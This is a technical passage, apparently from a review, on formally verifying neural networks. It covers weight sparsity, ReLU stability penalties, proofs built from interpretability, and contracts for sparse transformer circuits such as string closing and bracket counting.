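The times in the first row are not directly comparable with the others because the verifier had an hour per image there and two minutes elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues also tried only the first 100 images there because verification was so slow. Even with thirty times as long per image, the verifier proved robustness for fewer than a quarter as many images. Weight sparsity reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. However, an L1 penalty shrinks the weights as well as removing some, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the zeros.

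They then penalised instability directly. For a neuron whose total lies between l and u, they added the term

−tanh(1 + u × l)

to the training objective. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. If l is −1 and u is 3, the term is about 0.96, so training has a reason to move the range away from zero. With a strong penalty, an MNIST network had only 16% as many unstable neurons and the verifier ran 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Penalties that cost less than half a point made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

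On CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered accuracy much more. For the larger of the two limits on pixel changes, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The network became easier to verify but somewhat less robust in practice, with accuracy under a strong attack falling from 31.28% to 26.78%.

Larger networks were also harder to verify. On MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3, a larger network trained with the penalty resisted attacks on 93.25% of images, slightly more than the small network's 92.05%. But the verifier proved the larger network robust on only 59.60% of images, compared with 80.68% for the small one.

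### Later work on pruned networks

The verifier in these experiments came from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which had already tried setting small weights to zero in a trained network. With those weights removed, the solver timed out on fewer images, and test error rose only slightly until more than 80% of the first layer's weights were zero. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) found similar benefits with branch and bound, and some of its sparse networks matched the dense originals in both ordinary and provable accuracy.

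Some methods help a verifier more than deleting the smallest weights does. *VNN* (2023) chooses which weights to remove while requiring the network to stay robust, and reports networks up to 46 times more "verification-friendly" on MNIST than those pruned by size alone. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) trains for stability instead. In one MNIST network with pixel changes of 0.3, more than half the neurons were stable, while competing methods left almost none, but the verifier still could not confirm every property of that network.

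Pruned copies of a network can help a verifier find errors in the original. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this on 160 verification problems for small ReLU networks. They searched each pruned copy for an input that changed the label, then checked every candidate on the original. With 90% of the weights removed and no retraining, this was faster than searching the original directly on 92.5% of the problems, even though the pruned copies classified inputs at close to chance accuracy. But a failed search doesn't prove that the original is free of errors, because an input might change the original's label without changing the copy's.

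*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) extends a guarantee from the pruned network to the original. If no output score differs between the two by more than τ anywhere in the region, the lead of one score over another differs by at most 2τ. For example, if τ is 0.2 and a verifier proves that the right label leads by at least 0.5 in the pruned network, the label leads by at least 0.1 in the original. This still requires bounding τ over the whole region, and a large pruning error makes the result useless.

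Other work exploits stability after training. Boyer et al. (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, remove neurons that are always active, since these output their input sums unchanged. Their verifier relaxes the problem into a semidefinite program. Removing the neurons cut its running time by more than half in some settings but loosened the bounds. The bounds loosened less when more neurons were stable.

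In reinforcement learning, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning by itself can only improve a certified robustness bound. The bound limits how much a network's output changes, so a network with an excellent bound can still do its job badly. In experiments on simulated walking robots, one robot kept its performance with up to about 70% of the weights removed, while another's performance collapsed past 50%.

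### Why the worst case stays hard

None of this removes the worst case, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Proofs of this kind encode a problem already known to be hard, such as 3SAT, as a network. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

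A simplified version of the construction needs only two kinds of neuron. With true as 1 and false as 0, ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 when the condition above fails and 0 when it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which, for x from 0 to 1, is zero only at the two ends. The sum of all these results is zero only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach zero could therefore solve any 3SAT puzzle quickly.

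No neuron before the final sum has more than three nonzero incoming weights. With 3,000 variables, a neuron that checks a condition uses 1 in 1,000 of its possible weights, the same share as in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. So limiting L0 doesn't make verification easy in general. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that reachability stays hard with just one layer and minimal requirements on the weights. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), calls the hardness "quite robust".

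These results concern networks built to encode puzzles. Trained networks may be much easier to verify, and Xiao and colleagues' experiments show that some are. But a guarantee that verification will be easy would have to restrict how the edges are arranged as well as how many there are. Suppose ten blocks of ten neurons form a chain, and each block's only input is a single number from the block before. A verifier can work out the exact range of each number in turn, with at most 1,024 cases per block. That is at most 10,240 cases in total, compared with up to 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 neurons with unrestricted connections.

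### Transformer parts that resist proof

The MLP layers in Gao and colleagues' models use GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU that no finite set of straight pieces matches exactly. GELU is probably the easiest part of the models to replace. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used LeakyReLU, which has two straight pieces, in a model of GPT-2's size and measured essentially no loss in prediction on web text.

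Attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and both vary with the input. Verifiers often enclose such a product between two planes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the standard ones. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, they are

−x − y − 1 ≤ xy ≤ x − y + 1

At x = y = 0 the product is 0, but the planes bound it only between −1 and 1. Softmax, which turns the match scores into proportions, adds more slack because verifiers commonly break it into an exponential, a reciprocal and another product, each with its own error.

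*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and computes tighter bounds for it. Given a separate range for each score, it finds the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the proportions. This is the best bound possible from those ranges alone, so tighter bounds must use relations between the scores. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how attention heads in pretrained transformers behave for all inputs near a chosen one, partly by using the fact that the proportions add up to one.

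Sparse circuits may avoid some of these products. The query in the string-closing circuit is nearly constant, so a verifier could treat it as exactly constant. Each match score would then be a linear function of the key and only the softmax would remain, but the proof would apply to a slightly altered model.

Two channels with no weight between them still affect each other through RMSNorm, because its divisor depends on every channel. The same happens with softmax, where raising one score lowers every other proportion.

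AbsTopK also makes each channel's output depend on the other channels, and that output can jump. Suppose it keeps the larger of two activations. The inputs 1.00 and 0.99 give 1.00 and 0, while 0.99 and 1.00 give 0 and 1.00. Changing each input by 0.01 changes each output by 1. A ReLU also switches between two rules, but its output doesn't jump because the rules agree at zero, where it switches.

A verifier can express this kind of selection as a set of comparisons between numbers, but it may have to consider many outcomes. If 20 activations are close enough to the threshold to compete for the last 10 places, there are 184,756 possible selections. Sparsity also reduces the work, because any activation that stays well below the threshold throughout the region is exactly zero and the verifier can ignore it.

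Somani replaced the parts of the model that were awkward to verify. Fine-tuning removed all 25 normalisation steps from the GPT-2-sized model, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. Sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, replaced softmax. In the circuit under study, a short program that picks tokens by their identity and position replaced the query-key calculation. In a much smaller model, the logical statements needed per edge fell from about 113,000 with a piecewise-linear normalisation to 66,000 without it, and to 31,000 with programs in place of learned attention.

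At GPT-2 scale, checking a three-edge quote-closing circuit on 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, whereas the older encoding took about 494 seconds just to set up one prompt. The new method handles one prompt at a time, which fixes the program's choices and the sign of every neuron, so it needs no case splitting. The guarantee covers only the listed prompts and small changes to the final residual stream, and it applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the model's original attention. Somani started from a dense model and suggests weight-sparse training as a better starting point, but apparently no one has published a test of these replacements in a weight-sparse transformer.

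### Proofs built from an explanation

Most verifiers use a network's weights without any account of what those weights do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a mechanism makes a proof shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they were right on 99.92% of sequences.

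The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. Each strategy computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and a general argument shows that the bound holds. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

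The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy. A much shorter proof uses a theorem about averaging to show that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, each made only from that sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

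Shorter proofs make worst-case assumptions about parts of the model separately instead of checking how they combine. One of the best takes 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2%, while others of similar length guarantee almost nothing. Among proofs that describe the attention scores by one dominant pattern, the bounds were tighter for models whose scores fit that pattern better, so a more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

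Such proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two earlier explanations of networks trained on the same algebraic task that seemed valid but contradicted each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned those explanations and a new one into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

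The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. An explanation leaves a small, noise-like part of each weight matrix unexplained. These parts mostly cancel in the real model, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

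Suppose a layer multiplies 100 unexplained values, each of size 0.1 with a random sign, by weights of 0.1 and adds the results. The typical total is about 0.1 because the signs mostly cancel, but the worst case is 1. If the next layer does the same with 100 such totals, the typical result is still about 0.1 but the worst case is 10, and a third layer brings the worst case to 100.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a proof by hand for every model. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers with one learned set of features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer:

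new bound = K × old bound + error added by this layer

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 in each of eight layers, an error of 0.01 at the start could grow to as much as 0.01 × 3⁸, or about 66. Useful bounds were obtained for single MLP layers but not for a whole model.

### Would exact zeros stop the errors growing?

There is a good argument that exact zeros would slow the growth of the worst-case error. In the example above, each layer multiplied that error by 100 × 0.1 = 10. If each neuron instead had four weights of 0.5 and the rest were zero, the total squared weight would be the same, but each layer would only double the worst-case error. The error would still grow, but by a factor of 256 over eight layers instead of 100 million.

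Zeros also reduce the computation needed to multiply the matrices exactly, so a proof needs no worst-case assumption about how they combine. If every row of each matrix has four nonzero weights, each row of a product of two matrices has at most 16, and each row of a product of three has at most 64. A product of five can have 1,024 per row, half the width of a standard weight-sparse model. So exact multiplication works over short stretches of the network.

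Neither argument covers the errors that come from incomplete explanations, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for only a minority of nonzero weights. A proof that relies on an explanation still has to assume the worst about what the explanation leaves out. The layer-by-layer formula also has trouble with AbsTopK, whose output can jump, so it has no finite K. A proof would first have to show that AbsTopK selects the same entries throughout the region.

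The closest evidence comes from the crosscoder experiments, which made interactions between features sparser while the model's weights stayed dense. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but increased reconstruction error by 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full description recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. This reduced one error term in the proof, but the total error was still too large for a guarantee about the full model.

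As of October 2026, there seems to be no published compact proof for a weight-sparse transformer. Gross and colleagues' task would suit a first test. Researchers could train the same small model with most weights at exactly zero, apply the same 102 strategies, and compare each guarantee with the exact accuracy, since the model is small enough to run on every sequence.

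## Whether a contract can be stated over a sparse circuit

Exact zeros can shorten a proof about a circuit in a language model only after someone has stated what the circuit is supposed to guarantee. This statement is the circuit's contract, and how hard it is to write depends on the circuit's interface.

### How narrow an interface has to be

An interface is narrow enough for a contract when few values cross it and people know what each value means and what range it stays in.

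The number of incoming values matters because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with it. Suppose a guarantee depends on k incoming values in some complicated way, and an engineer checks it by splitting each value's range into 100 intervals and testing every combination. There are 100ᵏ combinations, which is 10,000 for two values and 10²⁰ for ten. A computer testing a million combinations per second would need about three million years to check all 10²⁰.

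Verifiers avoid most of this work by bounding whole ranges at once. If the guarantee is linear in the incoming values, one calculation covers every cell. But ranges ignore how the values depend on one another, as x and 1 − x do in the earlier example. A verifier that splits the ranges to recover this dependence has to work through the cells again.

A wide interface is costly even when the guarantee is linear. Somani proved a quote-closing circuit correct on 1,280 listed prompts in a rebuilt model of GPT-2's size, with every edge outside the circuit set to zero. The proof allows for disturbances only at the last step, where each of the 768 residual channels may be off by up to ε. If the right token leads the wrong one by m, and their weights on channel i differ by wᵢ, the answer cannot change as long as

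ε < m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₆₈|)

Across the 1,280 prompts, this limit ranged from 0.015 to 0.036. The proof also holds for the full model if everything the other heads and neurons add stays within the limit on every channel.

Sparse weights would loosen that limit. With a lead of 2 and all 768 differences equal to 0.1, the limit is 2/76.8, or about 0.026. If four channels hold the same total squared weight, each difference is about 1.39 and the limit is 2/5.54, or about 0.36, which is about 14 times as large. The other 764 channels then need no limit.

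### A contract for closing a string

Gao and colleagues describe several circuits, and the string-closing circuit is the easiest to write a contract for. Its two neurons, one key channel and one value channel together have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An attention head finds the opening token and copies the type of quotation mark to channel 83, which becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The derivation below uses made-up numbers because nobody seems to have published proven ranges for these values.

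Take a passage of n tokens with one opening token, and suppose that this token's match score is at least s higher than any other token's. The opening token's share of the attention is smallest when all the other scores are exactly s lower, so

share ≥ e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With s = 10 and n = 256, this gives 22,026/(22,026 + 255), or about 0.989.

Now suppose that the value at the opening token is at least a after a double mark and at most −a after a single one. Let every other token's value lie between −e₀ and e₀, and let d be a bound on everything that enters by the edges outside the circuit. After a double mark, the value that reaches channel 83 satisfies

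output ≥ share × a − (1 − share) × e₀ − d

With a = 2, e₀ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the output is at least 1.977 − 0.006 − 0.5, or about 1.47. After a single mark it is at most −1.47. The contract is then:

- **Assumption:** the passage has exactly one opening token and at most 256 tokens, and s, a, e₀ and d have the values above.
- **Guarantee:** channel 83 is at least 1.47 if the string opened with a double mark and at most −1.47 if it opened with a single mark.

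A second, simpler contract has to connect channel 83 to the prediction. It guarantees that the correct closing token gets the higher score, and its assumption has to limit whatever else adds to the scores of the two closing tokens. The dense bigram table adds to these scores, but only its two columns for the closing tokens matter here, so a computer can find the table's largest possible push towards the wrong token by comparing 2,048 pairs of numbers.

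### What each assumption costs

The length limit adds almost no restriction, because the model reads at most 256 tokens anyway. The share also depends only weakly on length. If n doubles, increasing the score gap s by ln 2, or about 0.69, keeps the share unchanged.

Requiring exactly one opening token is a stronger assumption than requiring one open string, because a closed string's opening token stays in the passage. Suppose a finished single-quoted string comes before an open double-quoted one, and both opening tokens match the query equally well. Each gets about half the attention, their values of −2 and 2 cancel, and the output is close to zero. Assuming one open string is therefore not enough unless the contract also guarantees that the later opening token scores higher. Gao and colleagues found that some key channels grow steadily through a passage, which makes a head attend more to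 recent tokens. If the key channel in this circuit gave the later opening token a score 3 higher than the earlier one's, the later token would get e³, or about 20, times as much attention, and the output would keep about 90% of its strength.

Most of the numbers in the contract could come directly from the weights. The two neurons read channels that the token embeddings write to, and the vocabulary has 2,048 tokens. If nothing else affected those channels, a computer could run each token through the circuit once and read off exact values for s, a and e₀. The strongest reason to want a circuit that depends on so little is that those 2,048 checks would cover every passage of 256 tokens, of which there are about 10⁸⁴⁸.

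The hard part is d. The circuit leaves out 32 of the 41 edges, and each omitted edge that leads into the circuit needs a bound. Any other neuron or head in the layers between can also write to the residual channels that carry the signal, and the 41 edges don't include those connections.

Normalisation bounds each channel, but only loosely. After RMSNorm the squares of the channels average 1, so in a model with 2,048 channels no channel can exceed √2048, or about 45. If eight outside channels reach the output with weights of 0.1, bounding them separately limits their total contribution to 8 × 0.1 × 45 = 36. Because their squares sum to at most 2,048, the limit can be tightened to about 12.8, which is still far larger than the signal of 2. A useful value for d therefore requires a proof about the earlier layers.

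A disturbance in the value channel adds to the output, but one in the key channel changes the score gap, which is exponentiated. If outside edges cut s from 10 to 5, the share falls from 0.989 to 0.37. Activity in unrelated channels can cause a similar loss without any edge. If it doubles the RMSNorm divisor, the key and the value both halve. The output before subtracting d is then 0.37 × 1 − 0.63 × 0.25, or about 0.21, so the guarantee no longer holds. The contract therefore also needs a range for the divisor, which adds to the interface a single value that depends on every channel.

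An engineer who cannot prove these bounds could check them while the model runs. A monitor would reject the prediction whenever an incoming value fell outside the range the contract assumes. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed a similar monitor for the car. The guarantee would hold on every passage the monitor accepts, but nobody would know in advance how many passages it would reject.

### Bracket counting and the length limit

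The contract for the bracket-counting circuit has to restrict input length. In the simplified version described earlier, the circuit treats a list as nested when the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens is above 0.15.

Suppose the input is a list of n tokens with nothing before it. The circuit is right about a flat list with one opening bracket if 1/n is below 0.15, which means at least 7 tokens. It is right about a nested list with two opening brackets if 2/n is above 0.15, which means at most 13. A true contract would have to be limited to lists of 7 to 13 tokens. With a threshold of θ, the range runs from 1/θ to 2/θ. Lowering the threshold widens the range and moves it to longer lists, but the upper limit is always twice the lower one.

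Real nested lists open a bracket for every row, which raises the average. The condition is therefore on bracket density, and a nested list must have more than one opening bracket per 6.7 tokens. The simplified circuit doesn't subtract closing brackets, so a finished list earlier in the file raises the average as much as a stray bracket in a comment does. The assumption therefore has to restrict the text before the list as well as the list itself.

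Such a contract is awkward but easy to check, because a short program can count the tokens and brackets in any passage. An engineer who tried to prove "the model closes nested lists correctly" would discover the failure on long lists without testing any, because the length n would remain in the inequality.

### Circuits that come with a proof

Writing contracts by hand takes a fresh idea for each circuit. Hadad and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead put a formal verifier inside the search for a circuit. The search keeps only circuits for which the verifier can prove agreement with the full network. They define two kinds of agreement, each with a tolerance δ:

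1. **Input robustness.** The rest of the network stays frozen at constants such as zero. For every input in a continuous region, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most δ.
2. **Patching robustness.** The input to the circuit is one of a few reference inputs. The rest of the network may take any values that it would produce on some input in a region, and the circuit's output still differs from the full network's by at most δ.

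Ordinary verifiers analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network into one. One copy is the full network, and the other is the circuit copy. To test input robustness, both copies receive the same input, and every node outside the circuit is frozen in the circuit copy. The verifier then looks for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. To test patching robustness, the full network receives any input z from the region, and the circuit copy receives a reference input. Each node outside the circuit in the circuit copy takes the value it has in the full network on z. The verifier covers all such values, whereas causal scrubbing samples them at random.

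Patching robustness is close to a contract. The assumption is that the values patched in from outside the circuit are ones the network can really produce, and the guarantee is that the circuit's output is within δ of the full network's. Later proofs can then use the circuit alone, because a label that leads by more than 2δ in the circuit also leads in the full network. But proving the guarantee requires analysing the whole network along with the circuit, so that proof can't be done one part at a time.

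They tested the method on four image tasks: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (camera images from taxiing aircraft). The nodes were neurons for MNIST and whole convolutional filters for the others. For comparison, they searched for circuits the usual way, by checking agreement on sample inputs or with the rest of the network frozen at zero or at its average. They then used the verifier to check whether those circuits also agreed across the whole region. The table gives the share that did, and the average time to find a circuit with a proof.

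| Task | Sampled circuits: all inputs | Zero ablation: all outside values | Mean ablation: all outside values | Time with proof: inputs / outside values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% | 50 min / 90 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% | 10 min / 12 min |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 17 min / 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 min / 3 min |

The circuits found with the verifier pass by construction. The usual searches took less than a second, but most of the circuits they produced fail somewhere in the region. Mean ablation was not clearly more reliable than zero ablation, which matters for the dispute over which to use in weight-sparse models.

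The guarantee did not make the circuits much larger. With input robustness, the circuits had 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10 and 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on MNIST. With patching robustness, the MNIST circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 from zero ablation.

These results come from small vision networks that researchers use to benchmark verifiers. None of the networks is a transformer, and none was trained to have sparse weights. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers remain too limited for state-of-the-art models.

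### Four meanings of "smallest"

A smaller circuit usually has a narrower interface, so it matters which definition of "minimal" a circuit search uses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six parts output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines them with ⊕. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so its output is x₂.

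| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

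In the locally minimal circuit, parts 2 and 3 both output x₁ and cancel each other. Removing only one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves part 1, which gives the right answer on its own.

The simplest search goes through the parts once and removes each one if the verifier confirms that the circuit still agrees with the model without it. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees local minimality. A binary search needs far fewer verifier runs but guarantees only quasi-minimality. By Gao and colleagues' definition of a node, a standard weight-sparse transformer has about 180,000 nodes, so one pass would take about 180,000 verifier runs, while a binary search would take about 18. Starting from a circuit found by pruning would avoid most of the runs in a full pass, if the verifier can prove that this circuit agrees with the model.

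A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Correctness under zero ablation is not monotonic, because adding back one half of a cancelling pair can break a circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when a circuit must satisfy both kinds of robustness at once and the values outside the circuit are drawn from a region at least as large as the input region.

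Their proof also requires that if the network can produce two sets of values separately, it can produce them together. Real networks often violate this condition. In the example with y₁ = x and y₂ = 1 − x, each value can be 1, but never both at once. An engineer could restore the condition by letting every outside value vary freely within its own range, as a contract with ranges does. The circuit would then have to work for combinations that never occur, so it might need more parts.

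To find the smallest correct circuit, Hadad and colleagues instead look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every correct circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the smallest choice that includes a member of each is {A, C}. When monotonicity holds and the list of blocking sets is complete, this choice is the smallest correct circuit. With a partial list, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any correct circuit. In their experiments, which listed blocking sets of up to three parts, the single-pass search sometimes found a circuit whose size matched the lower bound.

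### From a task template to a set of inputs

A contract's assumption must precisely describe a set of inputs, but Gao and colleagues describe their tasks with templates and examples. Precise descriptions are often easier to write for text than for pictures, because a program can easily check properties such as whether a passage has exactly one opening token. Most of the 20 tasks depend on Python's grammar, such as whether "in" or a colon comes next in a loop that starts with "for" or "while", so a parser could define both the inputs and the right answers.

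No grammar determines whether a file should be read or written given its name, so a contract for guessing this would need a list of names or a definition that somebody made up. The behaviours that Gao and colleagues most want to study for safety, such as deception and refusal, are more like this task than like closing a bracket.

Even for simple tasks, a circuit that works on many examples may not work on all of them. Somani searched for circuits in a dense GPT-2-sized model and tested each one on prompts the search had not used. A bracket circuit chosen on 256 prompts got 247 of 256 new ones right, and one chosen on 512 prompts got 255 of 256. In the last round, a bracket circuit chosen on 768 prompts got all 512 new ones right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads. A quote circuit with 17 edges missed one prompt in 512, which is excellent for an interpretability experiment but enough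 to refute a contract.

Somani then gave up on a general description and used the 1,280 prompts themselves as the assumption. This made the proof possible but limited it to those prompts, and the circuit fails on a short synthetic input that a solver found outside the list. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on a weight-sparse model, where circuits might be easier to separate.

### Values, nodes and channels that do more than one thing

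Some values in weight-sparse circuits encode information in their size, so a contract for the list-depth channel has to give separate ranges for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Because the channel holds an average, those ranges shift with the length of the passage and can overlap. Very sparse models may rely more on such values. If so, making weights sparser would leave fewer values on the interface but make each one harder to describe.

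Nodes that take part in several tasks are less of a problem for a proof than for a reader. Gao and colleagues report that, especially in more complex tasks, concepts often remain spread over several nodes that also do other work. Naming a node requires knowing everything it responds to, but a proof needs only a bound on its value. If the value neuron in the string circuit also responded weakly to an unrelated token, for example, e₀ could cover the extra response. But these bounds add up, and in a circuit with many such nodes, subtracting the bounds may leave no signal.

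The residual channels are the most serious obstacle, because every layer can write to all of them. In a standard model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, roughly ten neurons and attention channels per layer write to any given channel, compared with 10,240 in a dense model. Because the other weights are exactly zero, an engineer can list those ten with certainty. But if the first layer writes a signal and the last of eight layers reads it, about 60 other neurons and attention channels in the six layers between write to the same channel. Each of these reads about two channels, so the proof has to bound about 120 channels. One more step back would reach most of the 2,048. The proof therefore has to stop tracing back at some point and use a crude range, such as the limit of 45 from normalisation.

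A contract has an advantage over an ordinary circuit explanation because it does not need the circuit to be the only right one. Sheng and Fu found that researchers get different circuits depending on how they extract them, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes pruned circuits that follow a different rule from the full model. A contract can use any circuit if the proof accounts for everything that crosses the circuit's boundary. If the stated rule is wrong for some inputs, the proof either fails or has to exclude those inputs explicitly.

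### The nearest thing to a proof

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a formal proof about a circuit inside a weight-sparse transformer. The closest attempt is a separate experiment by Somani on quote and bracket circuits derived from the work of Gao and colleagues. It does not encode the circuits for a verifier directly, but uses a stand-in:

1. Record the circuit's answers on a bounded set of simplified inputs.
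2. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to give the same answers.
3. Search a restricted programming language for a short program that matches the circuit on examples.
4. Ask a solver whether the program and the surrogate ever disagree anywhere in the bounded set.

For brackets, the solver proved that they never disagree. For quotes, the program had matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit and the surrogate chose a single quotation mark, while the program chose a double one. A programmer would expect the program's answer, but the program did not describe the circuit correctly.

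The bracket proof is about the surrogate, so it applies to the circuit only where the two agree, and it covers only the bounded set. The proof also treats the circuit in isolation, with simplified inputs, and omits the values that enter from the rest of the transformer, which the string contract above collects in d.
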